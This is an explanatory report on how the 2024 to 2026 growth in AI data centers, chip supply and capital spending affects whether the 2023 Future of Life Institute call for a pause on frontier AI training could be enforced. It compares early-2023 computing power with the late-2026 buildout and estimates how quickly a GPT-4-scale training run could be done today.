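# How the 2024 to 2026 data-center buildout changed the feasibility of an AI pause

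## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and how much computing power existed then?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to making the most powerful AI systems more capable. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. No laboratory did so. Since then, companies and governments have built data centers that each draw at least a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and have committed hundreds of billions of dollars a year to building more.

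This construction affects whether a pause could work. Developers produce AI systems by running large calculations on specialised chips, and the computing power available to them ("compute") limits how large those calculations can be. Compute is bulky, which makes it easier for outsiders to count than ideas or talent, and expensive, so the people who paid for it lose money when it stands idle. The letter and the hardware that existed when it appeared provide a baseline for judging what the later buildout changed.

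### The demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

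The letter's demand was narrower than much of the publicity suggested, because laboratories could go on selling and refining the systems they already had. The letter asked them to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, while policymakers set up new regulators and began to track "large pools of computational capability". A few days later, the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) listed better monitoring of hardware among the things a pause would give people time to do.

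The signatories cited a recent statement in which OpenAI had suggested that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. The signatories agreed, and added, "That point is now." But they demanded a full stop, while OpenAI had described only slower advances and had left the date open.

The letter did not specify a number of arithmetic operations or chips. Within a week, the journalist Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*, pointed out that the signatories had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. He added that capability had so far tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it. That connection matters for any rule because a developer knows the size of a planned training run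 beforehand but learns what the model can do only after training it.

### How to measure compute

A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. The developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for research. The same chips can often do both, and inference can be the larger job. Patel and Wong (2023) estimated in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that inference cost several times as much as training. A pause on training alone would therefore have left much of the hardware in use.

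The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation, for example a multiplication or an addition, is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). When a developer does not publish the total, analysts can estimate it from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. It falls below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, and its methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

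Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them can mislead. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began delivering in 2022. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) calculated a system's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed, at the lowest numerical precision its chips support, by the H100's speed at 8-bit precision. An A100, Nvidia's previous-generation chip, equals about 0.32 H100s. The unit suits training better than inference. Nvidia's H20 has only a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, as Pilz and colleagues note, but it performs comparably on some inference work because it moves data to and from memory quickly.

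### GPT-4 and the machines of early 2023

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros). OpenAI did not publish the figure. The best-known hardware details come from Patel and Wong's July 2023 article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the firm's figures, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32 to 36 percent. These numbers fit the formula above. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at 34 percent utilisation perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

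The agreement shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another. Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, meaning the true value may be up to 31 times higher or lower. So anyone who wanted to turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or a leak.

Microsoft built the machine. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* collects the company's public remarks, including a statement that it delivered the system in 2022. Pilz and colleagues tentatively place the machine in Iowa. State of AI's *Compute Index* and HPCwire's *Tesla Bulks Up Its GPU-Powered AI Super* (2022) give the sizes of other large A100 clusters from the period.

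| Cluster | A100 chips | H100-equivalents (approx.) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for OpenAI (GPT-4) | about 25,000 | 7,900 | *GPT-4 Tokens* |
| Meta, Research SuperCluster | 16,000 | 5,000 | State of AI |
| CINECA (Italy), Leonardo | 13,824 | 4,400 | State of AI |
| Tesla | 7,360 | 2,300 | HPCwire |
| NERSC (United States), Perlmutter | 7,168 | 2,300 | State of AI |

Companies with such a cluster did not necessarily devote all of it to one model. Meta described major projects that trained on thousands of chips for weeks at a time, well short of 25,000 chips for three months. Public reports also leave out most systems. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they could find only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity this way. Google in particular publishes little about its TPU chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 185,000 TPU v4 chips in the two quarters up to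 March 2023, equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. That is more than three times the computing power of the GPT-4 cluster, though the chips may have been spread over several sites.

These installations were small by later standards. Epoch AI estimates a system's power use by multiplying the chips' draw by factors that account for servers and cooling. For 25,000 A100s, this method gives about 20 megawatts, enough for some 16,000 American households. In Pilz and colleagues' data, no leading system passed 100 megawatts until 2024.

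Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents delivered worldwide from the start of 2022 to the end of March 2023. The true stock was somewhat larger, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts counting Nvidia chips in 2022 and Google chips around the start of 2023. However, delivered chips take time to come into operation. If the 400,000 figure is taken at face value, the machine behind the world's most capable model made up about 2 percent of the total.

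### What it cost

Estimates of GPT-4's cost differ widely because they count different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. It attributes only about $40 million to the final training run, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, because OpenAI could reuse them afterwards. Experiments and salaries cost extra. The forum post *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites leaks that put OpenAI's 2022 spending on compute and data at more than $400 million.

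Sums like these were too large for universities and most start-ups but small for the largest technology companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars in 2025* covers Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, grew by 70 percent a year after GPT-4's release. Working back from 2025 at that rate gives roughly $170 billion for 2023.

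Only a small part of this spending went into AI chips. Buyers spent about $10 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023 on the chips in Epoch AI's delivery estimates, at the prices Epoch assumes. Even if the five companies had bought all of them, the chips would have made up less than a fifth of their capital expenditure in 2023, though counting servers, networks and buildings would raise the share.

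### The six months after the letter

The period named in the letter ended in September 2023 without a pause. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute and helped lead the campaign, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He said he had never expected them to stop. In an interview for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said his main goal was to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down, and he pointed to the US Senate hearings that followed.

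An organiser has an obvious reason to describe his aims this way afterwards. His account has some support, because Akhil had already asked readers in his newsletter of 31 March how likely laboratories under commercial and geopolitical pressure were to pause.

Tegmark's demand had meanwhile become stricter. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed* quotes him as wanting work on more powerful models to stop until they can meet agreed safety standards. Such a halt has no fixed end and demands far more of a company than a six-month pause.

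Epoch AI estimates that suppliers delivered about 640,000 H100-equivalents between April and September 2023, considerably more than in the previous fifteen months combined. If every laboratory had paused while these deliveries continued, some of the new capacity might have sat unused and allowed faster progress afterwards, an effect called a compute overhang. In November, Microsoft entered a system of 14,400 H100s in a public ranking of supercomputers. The system had nearly twice the capacity of the GPT-4 cluster, and Lockwood reports that the company called it a "tiny fraction" of the full machine.

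### Four tests of feasibility

The feasibility of a pause depends on whether the rule would constrain AI developers, whether rivals would comply, whether the companies could withstand the pause, and whether it has political support.

A rule is binding if it stops companies from doing something they would otherwise do and if somebody can check that they comply. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have met the first condition in 2023, because no publicly known training run had clearly exceeded that level yet. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP contains three others from that year. GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2, both released in November, used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Google would probably have had to postpone it.

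Verifying compliance was the weak point, because no inspectorate existed and no law required anyone to report a training run. Tegmark considered the problem manageable, telling Albergotti that few companies produce the large chip installations, that these use megawatts of power, and that they can be seen from space. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Tegmark also expected the amount of hardware needed for a given capability to fall, and cited the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, weakens any rule that counts only chips or FLOP.

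Few companies were at the frontier, which Cottier and colleagues suggest could make it easier for rivals to coordinate on responsible development. But in July 2023 Patel and Wong expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Inflection, Character, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, among others, to match GPT-4 in the near term. Three of these eight are Chinese, so an agreement among American laboratories would soon have left out serious competitors. Tegmark thought this problem "overhyped", arguing that the Chinese government had its own reasons to keep its companies from building something it could not control.

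The direct cost of a six-month pause would have been bearable. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 15 percent of its value in six months. For the $800 million of equipment behind GPT-4, that means a loss of about $120 million if the chips had sat completely idle, but they could still have been used for inference, which the letter did not ask laboratories to pause. By comparison, Patel and Wong put Meta's spending on its virtual-reality "Metaverse" at more than $16 billion a year. The potential loss from falling behind a rival that kept going is much harder to estimate, and probably mattered more to laboratories.

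Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans favoured some kind of pause, and complained that the United States had no AI regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the letter, tweeted in March that a moratorium would be unrealistic without government enforcement, and that such enforcement would be "awful innovation policy". The signatories had named a government moratorium as their fallback, but no government imposed one.

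## What was built between 2024 and 2026, and who controls it?

Elon Musk signed the letter. In September 2024, less than eighteen months after it appeared, his company xAI was running a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. The site, Colossus 1, had roughly 13 times the capacity of the machine that trained GPT-4, and xAI doubled that capacity by February 2025. According to Pilz and colleagues, it then held 200,000 AI chips, had cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

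Amazon took the lead in June 2025 with a site in Indiana. Over the next twelve months the lead changed hands six times among Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Musk's company, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Colossus 2, currently the largest site, fits that trend almost exactly.

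### The largest sites

Epoch AI builds its records from satellite images, permits and company statements. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so analysts can count the cooling units on a roof to estimate how much power the hardware could draw. When they know the number of chips, they use a more reliable method, multiplying that number by the server power needed per chip. The result, called IT power, excludes the power used for cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

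The table gives the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking from November 2026.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
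| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first chips were running by October. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches satellite images with SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which describes two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips each and a further expansion of at least 220,000. Epoch AI believes all of these were in place by mid-June 2026. Each chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

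The Abilene site is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centers. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the site's chips and OpenAI as their only user. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that the last two started up around 1 November, based on how long the earlier ones took, but Oracle had given no date. Together the eight buildings would hold about 400,000 Nvidia chips.

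New Carlisle can draw more power than Abilene but has a fifth less compute, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per watt. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana. Later that month, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in three states. Epoch AI's latest estimate implies about 1.4 million in Indiana alone. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's capital cost at $39.3 billion, nearly 50 times the cost of the hardware behind GPT-4, though the New Carlisle figure also includes the buildings.

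Prometheus is the only one of the five whose owner, Meta, is also its sole user. Meta expanded the site's computing capacity from about 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to about 410,000 three months later.

Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then on record accounted for 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The rest was at sites Epoch AI had not catalogued, many of them probably smaller, and an inspectorate would have to find those too.

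### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The best-known AI laboratories had much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. Google DeepMind probably used a little under half of Google's chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than DeepMind, with Anthropic well behind and xAI probably fifth, after Meta's laboratory.

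That order may have changed since. Anthropic now uses New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimate for an Anthropic site at Lake Mariner, in New York State, from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents.

Concentrated ownership would help a government count chips, because five companies' records would cover most of them. But renting makes a pause harder to enforce. If a rule applied only to laboratories, the hardware's owners could rent it to someone else, so the pause would depend on nobody else wanting the chips. Capacity has already moved between rivals in this way. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. Epoch AI also recounts that OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene, but the records now list Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

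### What the companies spent

The yearly capital expenditure of the same five companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Extending the growth rate of 70 percent a year backwards and forwards from 2025 gives:

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $170 billion |
| 2024 | $290 billion |
| 2025 | just under $500 billion |
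| 2026 | $800 billion, if the growth continued |

The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, but spending appears to have kept rising steeply. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital expenditure was on track to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, during the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. By then, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product, twice its earlier share.

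Nvidia's data-center revenue shows how much of the money went into AI chips. Epoch AI lists it as $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year, $115.3 billion the year after that, and $131.4 billion in the first three quarters of the following year. Nvidia's sales grew far faster than the five companies' total spending, so a rising share of that spending probably went to AI.

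Some of the five companies' capital expenditure still did not go to AI. The market research firm IDC put worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, which cites The New York Times. That is well below the five companies' combined capital expenditure, although IDC may not count buildings and power equipment in the same way. IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1 trillion by 2029, which would mean growth of about a third each year, roughly half the pace of 2023 to 2025.

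### The United States and China

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. The American share is still rising. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026 and says that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but relies heavily on weaker ones.

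China's share is lower still when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference. Chip Briefing puts the Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips brings China's share to about 9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

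Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at a single site. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and export controls limit what it can manufacture. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked for working cooling equipment in images of the campus. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured traces left by turning fans. They concluded that three buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

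These chips amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye calculated that this is 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, using an estimate of 1,112,000 H100-equivalents for that site. Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to between 5 and 6 percent. Horinger is nevertheless one of the largest AI sites in China. Two others, including Huawei's Wuhu campus, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it, but Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 on 6 November after revising the mix of chips there.

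Chips hold China back more than buildings or electricity do. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count data centers of every kind and expect China to have more than 24 gigawatts at the end of 2026, though they caution that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. By their count, the United States has 56 gigawatts, the rest of Asia about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. China's share of this capacity, over a fifth, is about twice its share of AI compute.

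The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while the leading American sites should have several million by then. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan by the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek for a cluster of at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. If each chip performs about half as well as an H100, as Epoch AI assumes for these chips at Horinger, the cluster would have about as much compute as Horinger has today.

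A site of that size is small next to Colossus 2 but has ten times the capacity of the machine that trained GPT-4. Chinese companies are far behind in total compute, but they can still train models that a 2023-style ceiling would have covered.

### Sovereign compute

Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a government funds, hosts or directs for national purposes. The case for it is partly strategic. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Sovereign compute matters for a pause because a government with its own chips would have to stop its own project as well as those of private companies. So far, however, governments have announced much more of this capacity than they have brought into operation. Pilz and colleagues found that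 the share of AI supercomputing owned by governments and universities fell as companies expanded.

The largest project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. G42, a technology group with close ties to the emirate's rulers, will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. In Epoch AI's June 2026 records, the site had no running capacity but was expected to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December and 2 million at the start of 2028, more than Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, probably would not derail the global buildout but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

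The European Union's plans are smaller. The think tank interface describes 19 "AI factories" of up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, which give researchers and smaller companies access to compute. It also describes five proposed "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 each for training and running frontier models, which a €20 billion fund is meant to support. If the Union built all 24 at these sizes, together they would have slightly less compute than Abilene.

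A single commercial site at Sines, Portugal, could come close to the five gigafactories in computing capacity. The British company Nscale owns chips there that Microsoft uses. The site had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to have 470,000 by September 2027. Because the hardware is in Europe, European authorities could inspect it or cut off its power. They would have less influence over a model that an American company trained there and then moved elsewhere.

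Commercial operators also run the biggest sites in Southeast Asia. One in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, more than three times Horinger's current capacity. Epoch AI's June records list no owner or user for the site's chips. In Batam, Indonesia, Oracle owns about 84,000 H100-equivalents.

Frontier developers have not yet spread as widely as the hardware. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover almost every frontier training run today, though other countries with large sites could host runs by companies that wanted to avoid it.

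### Late and unbuilt capacity

Comparing Epoch AI's forecasts from the first half of 2026 with its records from the autumn gives an idea of how often large sites fall behind schedule. The comparison is rough because many start dates are estimates and Epoch AI sometimes changes a forecast when it learns more about the chips.

| Site | Earlier forecast | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 | reached in October |
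| Stargate Abilene | complete by the third quarter of 2026 | complete around 1 November |
| Prometheus | 1 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 | 770,000 in November |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 | reached in June |

Three of the four sites were late, by one to four months where the completion date is known. Colossus 2 was early. In August, Epoch AI did not expect its next expansion until February 2027, but by November the site had added about 360,000 H100-equivalents.

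Much of Stargate is still under construction. Of its seven US sites in Epoch AI's June records, only Abilene had running chips. Under the plans announced in 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, will own the hardware at two sites, and Oracle will own it at the other five. The New Mexico site should reach 1,750 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, so its records leave out projects that were announced but never started. The share of all announced capacity that is delayed or never built will therefore be higher than these cases suggest.

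Some of the waiting is for power and building equipment. At Abilene the main one-gigawatt substation was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025, and the site relied on a smaller one while Crusoe completed a gas-fired plant next door. At New Carlisle, two buildings had nearly complete roofs in December 2025, but in June 2026 workers were still installing the generators and cooling around them.

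Chips were also scarce. According to Epoch AI, production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. Supply has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Those shipments provided five times as much compute as the whole industry delivered between the start of 2022 and the letter. Money was a smaller obstacle, at least for the leaders. An August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier compute.

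Delays of this length would not have the effect of a pause, because a four-month delay postpones one site while others continue to open and total capacity keeps rising.

### Early 2023 and late 2026 compared

Two of the late-2026 figures in the final table are extrapolations. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found in its November analysis that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million at the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million in operation, because chips take about three months to install. Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, would then account for less than 4 percent of the compute in use, so closing it would barely change the total. The same was true of the largest site in early 2023. The other extrapolation, the spending figure, extends the 70 percent growth rate by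 one year.

The number of companies that could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 depends on how long the training is allowed to take. The table counts companies that own or use a single running site with at least the capacity of GPT-4's cluster. In early 2023 these were Microsoft, its tenant OpenAI, and Google, if enough of Google's chips were in one place. Meta and the Italian computing center CINECA had smaller machines that could have done the computation used to train GPT-4 in five to six months.

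Epoch AI's records for late 2026 list eleven owners of such sites: Alibaba, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Nscale, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI are listed as tenants. Several of the owners only rent out hardware and have no team that develops frontier models. The records cover only part of the world's compute, so other companies with enough chips are probably missing. The listed sites are in the United States, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal.

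| | Early 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known site | 7,900 H100-equivalents, about 20 megawatts | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 1,246 megawatts before cooling |
| AI compute delivered worldwide | about 400,000 H100-equivalents | about 50 million H100-equivalents (extrapolated) |
| Yearly capital expenditure of the five companies | about $170 billion | about $800 billion (extrapolated) |
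| Companies with hardware for a GPT-4-scale run | 3 known, including OpenAI as a tenant | at least 14, including 3 tenants |
| Countries with such a site | 1 known | at least 5 |

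## Would the 2023 rule still slow AI if it were applied now?

GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. The first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

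A government applying the 2023 rule today would therefore have to choose where to put the ceiling. It could take the letter literally and forbid new training runs larger than GPT-4's, or it could cap them at the size of today's largest runs. The lower ceiling would be much harder to enforce, because many companies now have the hardware to exceed it.

### The same run on today's chips

Rearranging the formula for a run's size gives its duration:

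seconds of training = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

For GPT-4, on 25,000 A100s at 35 percent utilisation:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.7 million seconds ≈ 89 days

For the same run on 500,000 H100-equivalents:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (500,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 121,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 days

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16-bit precision, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Training normally doesn't use sparsity, so the peak speed is half that, about 989 trillion. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion without sparsity and 624 trillion with it, and the calculation uses the lower figure. The exact size of the run matters less. The financial site Longport (2023) gave 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it reported the SemiAnalysis leak,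 and using that figure would add about two days to the first result.

Utilisation is the least certain input. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections, while Epoch AI usually assumes 30 to 50 percent. At any utilisation between 15 and 50 percent, the second run takes between one day and a little over three days.

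Spreading a single run over 500,000 chips would probably lower utilisation, because the chips would spend more time exchanging data. A developer could avoid this by training several models side by side. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) counted capacity this way and found that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. The site is no longer the largest.

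| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for a GPT-4-size run at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster | 7,900 | 89 days |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 | 9 days |
| Hypothetical site | 500,000 | 34 hours |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 11 hours |

A developer who wanted to break the rule could use a large site briefly or a small part of one for longer. A monthly inspector would have visited two or three times during GPT-4's 89 days of training, but a 34-hour run could fit between visits. A developer who took the full 89 days would need only about half a percent of Colossus 2, drawing less than 7 megawatts before cooling, and from outside the run would look like any other customer's work. To detect either method, inspectors would need continuous records from the chips.

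The developer would not need to own the chips either. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting enough H100s for the run would cost about $25 million to $50 million. This is close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's final run, so the price of a run this size has not fallen sharply. But more people can now get the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

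### Where the laboratories' compute goes

Large final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending using press reports about the company's finances. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure, which brought the total for research and development, including training, to about $5 billion.

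The final training runs of released models accounted for only about $500 million of this. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so inference's share was probably larger than it is in these figures.

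OpenAI's pattern does not seem unusual. Denain and Wu made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

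Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs still used a tenth of the research and development compute, banning them would have directly stopped about 5 percent of the company's computing.

That percentage understates the effect, because many experiments are preparation for a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to an expensive run. A ban would prevent that run, but the company could still use what it had learned to improve smaller models, and the freed chips would be available for other kinds of progress.

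### Better models without larger runs

One of these is reinforcement learning on a model that already exists. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful reasoning becomes more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most developers used to spend 100 times as much compute on the first phase of training as on everything after it. That changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways to use much more compute in the later phase. OpenAI then got better returns from reinforcement learning than from a bigger base model, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

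The resulting "reasoning" models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, discusses how these models affect regulation. On certain mathematics and science tests, an ordinary model of similar size would have needed ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model.

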